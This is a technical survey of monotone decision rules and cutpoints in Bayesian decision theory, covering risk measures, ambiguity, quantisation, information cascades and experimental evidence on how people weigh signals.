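So far the signal has affected the choice only through beliefs. It can also affect costs directly, as when a firm learns its own production cost but not the demand for its product. Even if good news favours more output at every level of demand, it may not do so on average across those levels, because the sum of single-crossing functions may not be single-crossing.

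Signed-ratio monotonicity, the condition in Quah and Strulovici's 2012 paper, rules this out by keeping a negative advantage from growing relative to a positive one as the signal s rises. They illustrate it with three functions: s² + 1 and e^(−s), which are always positive, and s³, which changes sign once. At s = −5, −4 and −1 the ratios and sums are:

| s | Size of s³ ÷ (s² + 1) | Sum of s³ and s² + 1 | Size of s³ ÷ e^(−s) | Sum of s³ and e^(−s) |
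|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4.81 | −99 | 0.84 | +23.4 |
| −4 | 3.76 | −47 | 1.17 | −9.4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | +1 | 0.37 | +1.7 |

The first ratio only falls, and the first sum changes sign once. The second ratio rises before it falls, and the second sum goes from positive to negative and back. The condition also holds for s² + 1 and e^(−s), since neither is ever negative. So one function can satisfy the condition with each of two others even when those two don't satisfy it with each other. With many states we therefore have to check every pair. Quah and Strulovici proved that single crossing holds for every set of weights if and only if every pair satisfies the condition.

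A lower marginal cost raises the firm's profit from extra output by the same amount at every level of demand, so no problem arises if the firm is risk-neutral. For other attitudes to risk, they give conditions under which output still rises, mainly that the firm becomes more willing to take a given risk as it gets richer, and that when demand is higher, the price is higher and proportionally less sensitive to output.

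Comparisons of risk aversion have the same structure, as *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* shows. One person is less risk-averse than another if, whenever she prefers a sure prize to a lottery, the other does too. A person's gain from taking the sure prize is the sum of its advantages over the lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The comparison must hold for every lottery, so this sum must be single-crossing in the person's risk aversion for every set of positive weights.

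Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2024), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, asked which utility functions keep single crossing when the options are lotteries. The decision maker knows the state but not which action will follow from her choice, as when a voter chooses between candidates whose policies she can't predict. To compare two lotteries, she weights the utility of each action by the difference in its probability between them. As Whitmeyer notes, these weights can be positive or negative, while Quah and Strulovici consider only positive ones.

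Squared error passes this test. The difference in expected loss between any two lotteries over ratings is linear in the state, so it crosses zero at most once unless it is zero everywhere. The ratings problem in which a two-step error has a loss of 1.05 fails the test, even though the sure ratings satisfy single crossing. The expected loss from a coin toss between 1 and 3, minus the loss from a sure rating of 2, is −0.475 for a poor restaurant, +1 for a fair one and −0.475 for a good one, so it changes sign twice.

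Apart from a term that depends only on the state, each utility that passes is the sum of two products, each multiplying a function of the action by a function of the state. The two functions of the state must also satisfy a ratio condition. *Convex Choice* (2024) points out that the framework also covers rank-dependent expected utility, in which people distort probabilities according to how good the outcomes are.

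### Crossing zero and crossing it with a slope

With a continuous signal, we may want to know how far a cutpoint moves when a payoff changes slightly. The usual calculation divides the change in the expected advantage of the higher action by the slope of that advantage at the cutpoint, so it needs a positive slope. Economists often infer both a single crossing and a positive slope from MLR. Orrillo (2026) showed in *Strictly Speaking* that the two conclusions require different conditions.

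Orrillo considers the advantage of a higher action over a lower one, which is negative in low states and positive in high ones, though it may be zero in places. Its expected value given the signal has strict single crossing if, whenever it is zero or positive at one signal, it is strictly positive at every higher signal. He proved that this holds for all such advantages exactly when the likelihood ratios rise strictly with the signal. If the ratio is constant over a range of signals, the decision maker can be indifferent throughout that range. With double exponential noise and states 0 and 1, for example, every reading above 1 has a likelihood ratio of 2.72, so a decision maker whose break-even ratio is 2.72 is indifferent between the two actions at all of those readings.

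The expected advantage has a positive slope wherever it equals zero, for every such payoff advantage, if and only if the score (the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the signal) rises strictly with the state. A normal reading with known variance meets this condition because its score is (x − y) divided by the variance. A strictly rising score implies strictly rising likelihood ratios, but the converse is false.

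Orrillo's counterexample uses the kernel exp(xy³), with states between 0 and 2. A kernel is a positive weight for each state and signal, like B(x,y). The ratio of the kernel at a higher signal to the kernel at a lower one rises strictly with the state, but the score is 3xy², which is zero in every state when y = 0. Let the higher action gain 1 if the state is above 1 and lose 1 otherwise. Its weighted advantage is

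(e^z − 1)² / z, where z = y³,

with the value 0 at y = 0. It is negative for y below zero and positive for y above it, but near zero it behaves like y³, so its slope at the cutpoint is zero.

Suppose the belief after signal y has a density proportional to this kernel. The expected advantage is (e^z − 1)/(e^z + 1), which is about y³/2 near zero. A fee of 0.001 on the higher action moves the cutpoint from 0 to about 0.126, and a fee a thousand times smaller moves it to about 0.0126. The cutpoint rises in both cases, as expected, but its rate of increase with the fee grows without bound as the fee approaches zero.

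In this example we can fix the slope by using z = y³ as the signal, which gives the advantage a slope of 1/2 at zero. The scale of the signal thus affects how fast a cutpoint responds, but not in which direction. But relabelling the signal cannot always give every payoff comparison a positive, finite slope at once. In Orrillo's example, from auctions in which bidders offer shares of a project's future payoff, the score at one signal is constant over a range of payoffs but rises outside it. Any relabelling that gives a positive slope to comparisons within the range gives an infinite slope to others.

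That example disproves a lemma by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2005), who had inferred a strict ranking of slopes from strictly rising likelihood ratios. Their ranking of the seller's revenue under different kinds of bids still holds in second-price auctions, where the proof depends only on the order of the expected payments. For first-price auctions, Orrillo adds a regularity condition on the set of permitted bids. He uses the weaker fact that, under strictly rising likelihood ratios, the slope at a crossing can be zero but not negative.

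When the list of signals is finite, there are no slopes to calculate. A small change in the costs usually doesn't move the cutpoints, as in the ratings problem.

### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

All these results use expected cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages the cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary expected cost, and a smaller α means more caution. For an uncertain cost c, its value is the minimum over z of

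z + E[max(c − z, 0)] / α.

Krishnamurthy and Bhatt (2015), in *Sequential Detection of Market shocks using Risk-averse Agent Based Models*, studied traders who see a private signal about a stock, then buy or sell to minimise CVaR. They report that the action is monotone in the signal, assuming that the signal table is TP2 and the costs are submodular. They also assume that the table of transition probabilities is TP2, because the stock's value can change. They print the submodularity inequality with the same reversed sign as the paper on ratings, but describe the direction correctly in words.

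For two actions, these assumptions are enough if each action's cost only rises or only falls with the state, as it must when there are just two states. Suppose both costs rise with the state. The worst outcomes for both actions then come from the highest states, and the difference in CVaR is the higher action's average extra cost over those states. A higher signal shifts this group of states upward, so the average never increases. The same argument works if both costs fall. If the lower action's cost rises and the higher action's cost falls, a higher signal makes the lower action worse and the higher action better under CVaR.

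With three states and costs that peak in the middle, the choice can fall. Consider this problem:

| State | Prior | Chance of a high reading | Cost of action 1 | Cost of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The signal has MLR, and action 2 costs 50 more than action 1 in state 1 and 1 less in states 2 and 3, so the costs are submodular. Let α = 0.2. After a low reading, state 2 has probability 0.9 and fills the worst fifth of outcomes under either action. The values are 100 for action 1 and 99 for action 2, so the decision maker takes action 2. After a high reading, state 2 has a probability of only 0.08, and the worst fifth now includes state 1, where action 2 costs 50 more. The values are 41.9 for action 1 and 43.2 for action 2, so she switches down to action 1. Someone who minimises expected cost does the opposite.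 The expected costs of actions 1 and 2 are 91.0 and 95.1 after a low reading, and 9.2 and 8.6 after a high one.

An expected-utility maximiser can be very risk-averse and still follow a monotone rule, so risk aversion alone does not cause the failure of monotonicity. She rescales the outcomes but gives each state the same probability for both actions she compares. CVaR gives extra weight to the states in which an action does badly, so the weight on a state can jump when its rank among the costs changes. A quantile avoids the problem when payoffs rise with the state, because every action is then judged by its payoff in the same state.

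The degree of caution also affects whether the signal changes the action. *Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022) reports that as α falls, a trader's action depends on her signal for a smaller range of priors.

### Several priors at once

A decision maker who is unsure of her prior may keep a set of priors, update each by Bayes' rule, and choose the action that minimizes the highest expected loss over the set. CVaR is also the highest expected loss over a set of beliefs, in this case all those that multiply no state's probability by more than 1/α.

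MLR and submodular costs do not guarantee a monotone rule here either, even when every prior in the set would give one. Suppose the readings are the same as in the last example, and that action 1 costs 0, 100 and 1 in the three states while action 2 costs 1, 99 and 0. One adviser gives the states prior probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and would take action 2 after either reading. Another gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and would always take action 1. After a low reading, the highest expected costs are 100 for action 1 and 99 for action 2, both from the first adviser. After a high reading, they are 40 and 40.2, both from the second. A cautious decision maker, who chooses the action whose highest expected cost is lower, therefore takes action 2 after a low reading and action 1 after a high one.

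*Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) avoids this by assuming that the payoff of the higher action rises with the state and the payoff of the lower action falls. If every belief in the set moves up with the signal, a higher signal improves the worst case for the higher action and worsens it for the lower one. With a single prior, it would be enough for the difference between the payoffs to rise with the state.

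Dziewulski and Quah (2024) defined first-order dominance between whole sets of beliefs. If the set after a higher signal dominates the set after a lower one in this sense, the weaker condition on payoffs, that payoff differences rise with the state, is again enough for the best action to rise with the signal. The simplest case is when every belief in the higher set dominates every belief in the lower one.

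A weaker condition is also enough. For every belief p in the lower set and q in the higher set, there must be a belief p* in the lower set and q* in the higher set such that p* + q* = p + q and q dominates p*. Let q be the worst belief for the higher action after the higher signal, and p the worst belief for the lower action after the lower signal. Replacing them with p* and q* shows that the higher action's worst-case cost minus the lower action's cannot increase when the signal rises. The example with two advisers fails this condition because no such p* and q* exist when p is certain of state 2 and q is the second adviser's belief.

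### Agents who care about their future choices

A person's payoff at one stage may also depend on how likely she is to take each action at the next, as in the model by Caplin and Leahy that Krishnamurthy (2020) uses in *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents. Human-Sensor and Cyber-Physical Systems*. Her best plan at the first stage may then be one she would not carry out at the second. Krishnamurthy therefore treats the person at each stage as a separate player, with the first anticipating how the second will act.

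Suppose a traveller can put down a deposit a on one holiday flat and later reads a review score s for another, where a and s are both between 0 and 1. Keeping the first flat is worth 4 to her, and switching is worth 6s − 2a. She switches if s exceeds (2 + a)/3, which is 0.67 without a deposit and 1 with a full one. Krishnamurthy proves that the second-stage choice always has such a cutpoint if the advantage of switching rises with s and equals zero at some score. The choice is monotone without MLR because the traveller observes the score itself, not a noisy signal of it.

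The first-stage choice takes a different form. She puts down either the full deposit or nothing, depending on how much weight she gives to anticipation. This result needs several further assumptions:

- her second-stage payoff is convex in the deposit;
- the cutpoint is convex in the deposit, which Krishnamurthy secures with a condition on derivatives;
- the payoff from anticipation is proportional to a measure of her state of mind;
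- that measure depends on the later choices and scores in a way that keeps it convex in the deposit.

A convex objective is highest at one end of its range, so she never chooses a partial deposit. The result gives no cutpoint in a first-stage signal because, under these assumptions, her deposit doesn't depend on what she observes at that stage. Krishnamurthy also draws on Caplin and Leahy to explain that she might avoid the reviews altogether because a good score for the second flat could lead her to forfeit the deposit.

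## What does a monotone rule keep of the signal, and what can others read from the action?

A decision maker who follows a monotone rule needs to know only which interval her signal is in. In the restaurant problem with squared error, the diner can replace the number of favourable reports with a label: "low" for none, "medium" for one or two, and "high" for three. Anyone who sees her rating and knows her rule can work out the label, but can't tell one favourable report from two.

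### What a merged label costs

Suppose a decision maker learns only that her signal lies in some group S. The weighted cost of action a is then the sum of W(a,y) over the signals in S, and she must choose one action for all of them. Merging the signals raises her expected cost by

minₐ Σ W(a,y) − Σ minₐ W(a,y), with both sums over the signals in S.

This amount is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some action is best at every signal in the group.

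Merging one and two favourable reports into a single "medium" signal does not raise the expected loss under squared error. When a two-step error has a loss of 1.05, a diner who knows only that the signal is "medium" has to compromise between ratings 1 and 3 by giving a 2. Her expected loss rises by 0.7 per cent, from 0.4061 to 0.4089. The increase is small because rating 2 was almost as good as the best rating at each of the two signals.

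A change in the prior can do much more harm. The diner with priors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives a 2 after one favourable report and a 3 after two. If she hears only "medium", she gives a 3, which is a poor choice if there was only one favourable report.

| Prior (poor, fair, good) | Cost of a two-step error | Best ratings | Expected cost with the count | Expected cost with the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
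| Equal | 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.425 | 0.425 | None |
| Equal | 1.05 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0.406 | 0.409 | 0.7% |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0.295 | 0.418 | 42% |

Three labels would still be enough for this last diner, but two favourable reports would have to share a label with three instead of with one.

The case of two states and two actions shows why no fixed grouping of signals works for every prior. The decision maker takes the higher action when the prior odds of the high state, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the signal, exceed a break-even value. Her cutoff for the likelihood ratio is therefore the break-even value divided by the prior odds. If two signals have different likelihood ratios, some prior puts the cutoff between them, and merging them then lowers her expected payoff. For example, a lender who has kept only each borrower's credit grade can't move her cutoff to a point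 within a grade when defaults become more common.

### Choosing a limited number of labels

Suppose the decision maker can choose the categories but is limited to D labels. Once she has decided which action follows each label, she should give each signal the label whose action has the lowest expected cost given that signal. Choosing D labels therefore amounts to choosing D actions from the list. Costs that satisfy single crossing still satisfy it after we remove some of the actions, so if the signal has the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLR), each of the best labels again covers an interval of signals.

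With two labels and squared error, for instance, the diner with equal priors does best to give a rating of 1 when there are no favourable reports and 2 otherwise. Separating three favourable reports from everything else is just as good. Her expected squared error is 0.546, compared with 0.425 when she knows the number of favourable reports and 0.667 when she knows nothing, so the best pair of labels keeps half the value of the reports.

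With two states, we don't need to assume MLR if we sort the signals by their likelihood ratios. The expected loss of each action is a straight line in the posterior probability of the high state. With D actions, the lowest of these lines divides the range from 0 to 1 into at most D intervals, with one action best in each. Since the posterior probability rises with the likelihood ratio, each action is chosen on an interval of likelihood ratios.

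In engineering, a quantiser is a rule that replaces a signal with one of a few labels. Tsitsiklis showed in *Extremal properties of likelihood-ratio quantizers* that quantisers with thresholds on the likelihood ratio are optimal for a broad class of objectives. One such objective is mutual information, the average amount by which the label reduces uncertainty about the state. *On the Uniqueness of Binary Quantizers for Maximizing Mutual Information* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2020) covers the case of a continuous signal, two states and two labels. It proves that a single threshold on the signal itself maximises mutual information if the likelihood ratio strictly rises or strictly falls with the signal.

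The objective still determines where the thresholds go. In the earlier example, signals 1, 2 and 3 had likelihood ratios of 0.2, 4 and 1.25, and acting high required a ratio above 2. With equal priors, the two-label grouping that keeps the most mutual information separates signal 1 from signals 2 and 3. It keeps 82 per cent of the information in the signal but is worthless for this decision. Signals 2 and 3 together have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the decision maker acts low whichever label she gets. Separating signal 2 from the other two keeps only 51 per cent of the information but all the value for the decision. These groups are intervals when the signals are ordered by likelihood ratio, though not in their original order.

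When labels arrive one after another, the belief changes between them, and the best threshold may change too. *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection* therefore limits its result to quantisers that stay the same over time or repeat in blocks. Within that class, some rule with likelihood-ratio thresholds is optimal in the limit as the penalty for each observation approaches zero.

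### How an observer reads an action

In the standard model of social learning, agents act in a fixed order, and each sees the earlier actions and one private signal. The public belief, π, is the set of probabilities that anyone could calculate from the actions so far. Each agent uses π as her prior, updates it with her signal, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

An observer who knows the public belief, the costs and the signal probabilities can work out which action the agent would take after each signal. For each state x and action a, he adds up the chances of the signals that lead to a:

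R(x,a) = Σ B(x,y), over all signals y at which the agent would choose a.

He then applies Bayes' rule with R in place of B, so the new public belief in state x is proportional to R(x,a)π(x).

Suppose a diner with equal priors and squared error posts a rating of 2. The observer infers that she heard one or two favourable reports, which has probability 0.48 at a poor restaurant, 0.75 at a fair one and 0.48 at a good one. His probabilities become 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. If he had known that she heard two favourable reports, he would have given "good" a probability of 0.45. The observer can lose a lot from the merged label even though the diner loses nothing. If he has the same loss function and priors as the diner in the last row of the table, he loses as much from seeing the rating instead of the reports as she lost from hearing only the label.

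If the signal has MLR and the rule is monotone, the table R also has MLR, so higher actions are still better news. This holds because when we merge neighbouring signals, the likelihood ratio of the group is a weighted average of the ratios within it and so lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

The observer's task is harder than the agent's in one respect. The table B is fixed, but R changes with the public belief, because the agent's cutpoints do. Krishnamurthy counts 2^Y − 1 possible tables for two actions and Y signals, leaving out the case in which no signal leads to action 1. When the rule must be monotone, only the Y + 1 assignments mentioned earlier remain, and these include that case. For ten signals, the count falls from 1,023 to 11. For three signals, the four tables are:

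| Signals that lead to action 2 | Chance of action 1 in state x | Chance of action 2 in state x |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | B(x,1) | B(x,2) + B(x,3) |
| 3 | B(x,1) + B(x,2) | B(x,3) |
| None | 1 | 0 |

Each table applies in one region of public beliefs. At the boundary between two regions, the agent is indifferent between the actions after one signal. Single crossing keeps the boundaries from crossing, since an agent who prefers action 2 after one signal also prefers it after every higher one. With two states, the regions are intervals of the public probability of the higher state. As that probability rises, a lower signal is enough for the agent to choose action 2, and we move up the table.

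### When agents stop using their signals

In the first and last rows of the table, the action doesn't depend on the signal, so others learn nothing from it. Suppose a restaurant is either poor or good, with equal probability. Diners visit in turn, and each hears three new private reports, with the same probabilities as before. She either recommends the restaurant or warns against it. The two mistakes are equally bad, so she recommends it if the odds of "good" exceed 1. The likelihood ratios of good to poor after zero, one, two and three favourable reports are 1/64, 1/4, 4 and 64. If every diner recommends the restaurant, the public odds change as follows.

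| Diner | Odds of "good" before she acts | Favourable reports she needs to recommend | Odds after a recommendation | Odds if she had warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | At least 2 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 8.6 | At least 1 | 17.5 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 17.5 | At least 1 | 35.6 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 35.6 | At least 1 | 72.4 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 72.4 | None | 72.4 | – |

The first recommendation multiplies the odds by 8.6, because it means the diner heard at least two favourable reports. The second only doubles them, because the second diner would have recommended the restaurant after just one. A warning from her would have been much more informative, since it would have meant she heard none.

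By the fifth diner the public odds are 72.4. Even if she hears no favourable reports, her own odds are 72.4/64 = 1.13, so she recommends the restaurant whatever she hears. Everyone knows this, so the public odds stay at 72.4 and every later diner is in the same position, which is called an information cascade. The thousandth diner knows no more from the earlier recommendations than the fifth did, although the diners before her have heard nearly 3,000 reports between them. At odds of 72.4, about one such cascade in 73 is wrong.

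With two states, a cascade starts when the public odds are so high that even the lowest likelihood ratio can't bring them below the break-even value, or so low that even the highest ratio can't bring them above it. More accurate signals widen the range of public beliefs at which no cascade starts. If the signal is a normal reading with the same variance in both states, its likelihood ratio can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero, so a cascade can't start at any public belief short of certainty.

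With a finite number of signals, a cascade is certain to start eventually. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles explain this with martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value equals their current value. The public belief is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so it must converge. Outside the cascade regions, there are only finitely many tables R, and under each of them every action changes the odds by at least some minimum factor. The belief therefore can't converge there, and it must enter a cascade region after finitely many steps.

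Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning*, distinguishes a cascade from a herd. In a herd, all agents take the same action from some point on. In a cascade, the public belief also stops changing. Every cascade implies a herd, but the herd can start before the cascade. In the example, the herd begins with the first diner and the cascade with the fifth, so the public still learns from each of the first four diners even though they all act alike.

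Cascades waste information because each agent ignores the value of her action to those who come later. Krishnamurthy also studies agents who take this value into account and either reveal their observation or copy the previous action. He shows that they can achieve a lower social cost than selfish agents, and that under further conditions, a boundary in the space of public beliefs determines when they should start copying.

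### Counting the same evidence twice

So far every observer has seen the whole sequence of actions and known what each agent had seen. An observer who ignores what each agent had seen can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the third diner learns that the public odds were 8.6 after the first recommendation and 17.5 after the second. If she treats these as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies them, she gets odds of 151. The correct odds are 17.5, because the second diner had already taken the first recommendation into account. The mistake is large enough to make the third diner ignore her own reports, so herding starts two diners too early.

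Krishnamurthy and Hoiles call this error data incest and give a way to remove it. They take a weighted sum of the logarithms of the earlier public beliefs, where the weights depend on who saw whose actions. In this example, the first belief gets a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. The method fails when it requires a non-zero weight on a belief that the agent has not seen. Suppose two friends read the same early review, and another person hears from both friends but never sees the review. She would have to subtract the review once to avoid counting it twice, but she can't do that without having seen it.

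Observers can also misread staged actions. Krishnamurthy recounts that in 1995 two writers secretly bought 50,000 copies of their own book from shops that the *New York Times* monitored for its bestseller list. They expected people to take high sales as a sign that informed buyers liked the book. He notes that the trick would have had little effect if people had known about it.

### Language models as sensors

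Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, apply the same model to software agents that read text. A language model reads a document and answers a few fixed questions about it. A separate program treats the answers as the signal, applies Bayes' rule and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a sequence of such agents ends in a cascade after finitely many steps, even if each agent also sees the signals of the previous few agents. In one example, agents using the open-weight model Mixtral judged in turn whether a user was spreading hate speech. The user was not, and the signals were correct 80 per cent of the time, but from one of two priors the agents settled on the wrong verdict. Because the separate program does the updating, the herding follows from the design and is not evidence that language models update this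 way on their own.

### An outsider who must decide when to stop

Even when all the agents' rules are monotone, the best decision rule for someone watching them can fail to be. Krishnamurthy considers an outsider who sees only the actions and wants to announce state 1 as soon as possible if it is true. She is penalized for a false alarm if she announces it when the state is 2, and for delay if she waits when the state is 1. If she saw the signals themselves, she would do best to announce state 1 once its probability passed a single threshold.

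In one of Krishnamurthy's numerical examples, each agent's signal takes two values and is correct with probability 0.85. Action 2 costs an agent 1 more than action 1 in state 1 and 2.57 less in state 2. A false alarm costs the outsider 2, and each period of delay costs her 1.8. She discounts future costs by 20 per cent per period. If the state never changes, the best decisions are:

| Public probability of state 2 | What the agents do | Outsider's best decision |
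|---|---|---|
| Below 0.064 | Always take action 1 | Announce state 1 |
| 0.064 to 0.621 | Follow their signals | Announce state 1 |
| 0.621 to 0.688 | Follow their signals | Wait |
| 0.688 to 0.818 | Always take action 2 | Announce state 1 |
| Above 0.818 | Always take action 2 | Wait |

The outsider announces state 1 when the probability of state 2 is 0.75, but waits when it is 0.65, even though state 1 is then more likely. At 0.75 the agents are in a cascade, so she would learn nothing by waiting. Announcing state 1 has an expected loss of 1.50, compared with 2.25 for waiting forever. At 0.65 the next action will reveal the next agent's signal. Announcing state 1 immediately has an expected loss of 1.30, compared with 1.16 for deciding after she sees that action.

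Krishnamurthy proves that in such problems, with two symmetric signals and a fixed state, the beliefs at which the outsider stops form at most three intervals. If the state has a small chance of changing in each period, the policy for a fixed state remains close to optimal. In his calculations with a 0.5 per cent chance, it almost coincides with the optimal policy. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles find a similar pattern for someone who watches risk-averse traders to detect a sudden change in a stock's value.

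Krishnamurthy proves that the outsider's lowest achievable loss when she sees actions instead of signals is at least as high as when she sees the signals, even if there are as many actions as signals. A single threshold is again optimal under further conditions. The main one is that no later action can move the belief out of the set where stopping now is at least as good as waiting one more period and then stopping. She should then stop as soon as the belief enters that set.

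### Cutpoints and equilibria

In a game, each player's payoff also depends on what the other players do. A bidder in an auction, for example, knows how much she values the object, but her best bid also depends on how the others bid. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, and it is not obvious that one exists unless players randomise.

Athey used cutpoints to prove that a large class of games has an equilibrium in monotone strategies. She assumes that whenever the other players use monotone strategies, a player's expected payoff satisfies single crossing in the player's own action and private information. The player then has a monotone best response, which a list of cutpoints can describe when there are finitely many actions.

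The key step is to show that the average of two optimal lists of switching points is also optimal. Suppose there are two possible bids, and it is optimal for a bidder to switch to the higher one at a value of either 0.3 or 0.5. She must be indifferent between the bids at almost every value in between, so she can also switch at 0.4. Athey uses the strong set order to extend this argument to any finite number of actions. Averaging the bids themselves would not work, because the midpoint of two permitted bids may not be permitted.

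The set of optimal lists is therefore convex, so Athey can apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that there are lists of cutpoints that are best responses to one another. The argument requires that no single value of a player's private information have positive probability, so that her choice exactly at a cutpoint doesn't affect the other players. Unlike earlier proofs that started from randomised strategies, it does not require the players' information to be independent. For games with a continuum of actions and continuous payoffs, Athey takes the limit of equilibria with increasingly fine lists of actions. First-price auctions need an extra argument, because a bidder's payoff jumps when a slightly higher bid wins the object.

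## Do people sort evidence into ordered categories and choose higher when it is better?

Under suitable conditions on the signal and the costs, a Bayesian never takes a lower action after a higher signal. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles claim that people typically make monotone decisions too, recommending a restaurant more highly the better their private impression of it. They also claim that people make ordinal decisions, because people convert numbers into ordered labels before choosing, as in the earlier examples of credit grades and of meals at $200 and $205.

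These examples are weak evidence. Credit grades are a reporting scale that the agencies designed, so we can learn little from them about how a lender thinks about the chance of default. The diner may treat the two prices alike because both fall into the mental category "high". But she might instead have a continuous sense of price that is too imprecise to register a 2.5 per cent difference, or she might notice the difference but have no decision that depends on it.

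Categories and imprecision lead to different predictions. If the diner uses fixed categories, she will treat two prices very differently when a boundary lies between them, and treat a more distant pair alike when none does. If her sense of price is imprecise, only the distance matters, and probably the relative distance. Suppose her impression of any price is off by about 10 per cent in either direction. She would then feel that $205 is more than $200 about 57 per cent of the time, and that $25 is more than $20 about 94 per cent of the time, although both gaps are $5. (She can read that 205 is the larger number, of course. The imprecision is in her sense of how much money it is.)

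### Naming a single magnitude

The classic evidence for categories comes from experiments in which people identify one magnitude at a time. The psychologist George Miller reviewed many of them in 1956 in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In one, listeners learned a number for each of several tones, then heard the tones one at a time and gave the numbers. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. As more tones were used, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is about what someone would convey by sorting the tones perfectly into six classes. For other magnitudes, the equivalent number of classes ranged from about four for saltiness to about ten for the position of a pointer on a line.

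This fits the idea that people think in a handful of ordered labels, but it doesn't establish it. The figure of six expresses how much information listeners convey, 2.5 bits, and a listener with a continuous, noisy impression of pitch could convey the same amount. The limit also applies only to tones heard alone. People can tell apart pitches that are much closer together when one tone directly follows another.

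The psychologist Donald Laming argued that people judge a magnitude only by comparing it with the previous one, and that such comparisons are little better than ordinal. Stewart, Brown and Chater built a model on a similar idea in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005). In their model, a listener who identifies tones by number has no lasting memory of how each one sounds. She takes the previous tone's number and adjusts it by her estimate of the step up or down.

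If this is right, ordinal comparison can work against monotone choice. People may give the same tone different numbers depending on the tone before it, so they may sometimes give a slightly higher tone a lower number. The diner's rating would likewise depend on the last restaurant she visited as well as on this one.

Stewart, Chater and Brown applied ordinal comparison to money and other attributes a year later in *Decision by Sampling*. They proposed that people value an amount by its rank among similar amounts that come to mind. Suppose a diner recalls meals at $15, $20, $30, $60 and $210. Prices of $200 and $205 both exceed four of the five, so she treats them alike. If she also recalls a meal at $202, she treats the two prices differently.

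This account comes closest to what Krishnamurthy and Hoiles describe. As long as she recalls the same meals, a higher price never gets a lower rank. But the boundaries between her categories are the prices she remembers, so they change with her experience, and the categories become finer as she recalls more meals.

### Smooth responses to stronger evidence

A different line of research attributes the same imprecision to noise. In 2021 Khaw, Li and Woodford published experiments in which people chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a 58 per cent chance of a larger one. People chose the gamble gradually more often as the ratio of the larger sum to the smaller one rose, as we would expect if their impressions of the two amounts were noisy. If they used fixed categories, we would expect their choices to change abruptly at some ratios and stay the same between them.

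Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how people respond to evidence of varying strength. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability, and a participant who knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck saw the suit of one card. She then stated the probability of each deck, and more accurate answers gave her a higher chance of a bonus. The analysis covers 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest card pointed to the right deck 50.5 per cent of the time and the strongest about 95 per cent. Few earlier experiments had used weak evidence, and in a survey of 21 papers with similar two-sided signals, none had a signal that was right less than 60 per cent of the time.

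Average beliefs rose with the strength of the evidence, but less steeply than Bayes' rule requires. Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength S of a card by the absolute value of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. They found that people acted on average as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76.

The exponent is below 1, so people overstate weak evidence and understate strong evidence. The following beliefs come from this formula.

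| How often the card is right | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief on the fitted curve | Weight on the card (Bayes = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51.9% | 1.91 |
| 55% | 55% | 56.5% | 1.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 60.9% | 1.10 |
| 70% | 70% | 68.5% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 80% | 75.6% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 90% | 83.3% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 95% | 88.1% | 0.68 |

The two columns of beliefs cross at about 64 per cent, which explains why experiments with stronger signals had mostly found that people react too little.

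With two possible states, an error of this kind moves the cutpoints, but stronger evidence for the high state still never leads to a lower action. Suppose someone should act only if she is at least 80 per cent sure. A Bayesian acts on any card that is right at least 80 per cent of the time, while someone who follows the fitted curve needs a card that is right at least 86 per cent of the time. For an action that requires only 55 per cent certainty, the cutpoint falls from 55 to about 53.6 per cent.

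The results also support noisy perception over sorting into categories. When Augenblick and colleagues plotted perceived strength against true strength on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. If people had sorted cards into "weak", "medium" and "strong" using the same boundaries, average beliefs might have been flat within each category and jumped between them. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people perceive the logarithm of the strength with random error and allow for the error by moving their estimate towards a typical strength. Consistent with this, people whose perceptions were more variable made larger errors with both weak and strong evidence. People who answered all three questions correctly on a test of reflective thinking overweighted weak cards much less than people who answered none correctly, with a difference in weight of 0.52.

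A noisy perceiver's average response rises with the evidence, but she doesn't strictly follow a monotone rule, because she sometimes ranks stronger evidence below weaker evidence. If the random error in the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, then about one time in six she will rank a card below one that is half as strong.

Reversals can also occur when people combine several cards. In a further treatment, participants saw three cards at once and gave too little weight to the number of cards. Suppose someone counts three agreeing cards as two. If each card is right 60 per cent of the time, her belief should rise to 77 per cent, but it rises only to 69 per cent. A single card that is right 72 per cent of the time might bring her to 72 per cent. The single card is weaker evidence than the three cards together, but it leaves her with a stronger belief. This hypothetical example shows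 how a person can respond in the right order to each kind of evidence but in the wrong order when she compares the two kinds.

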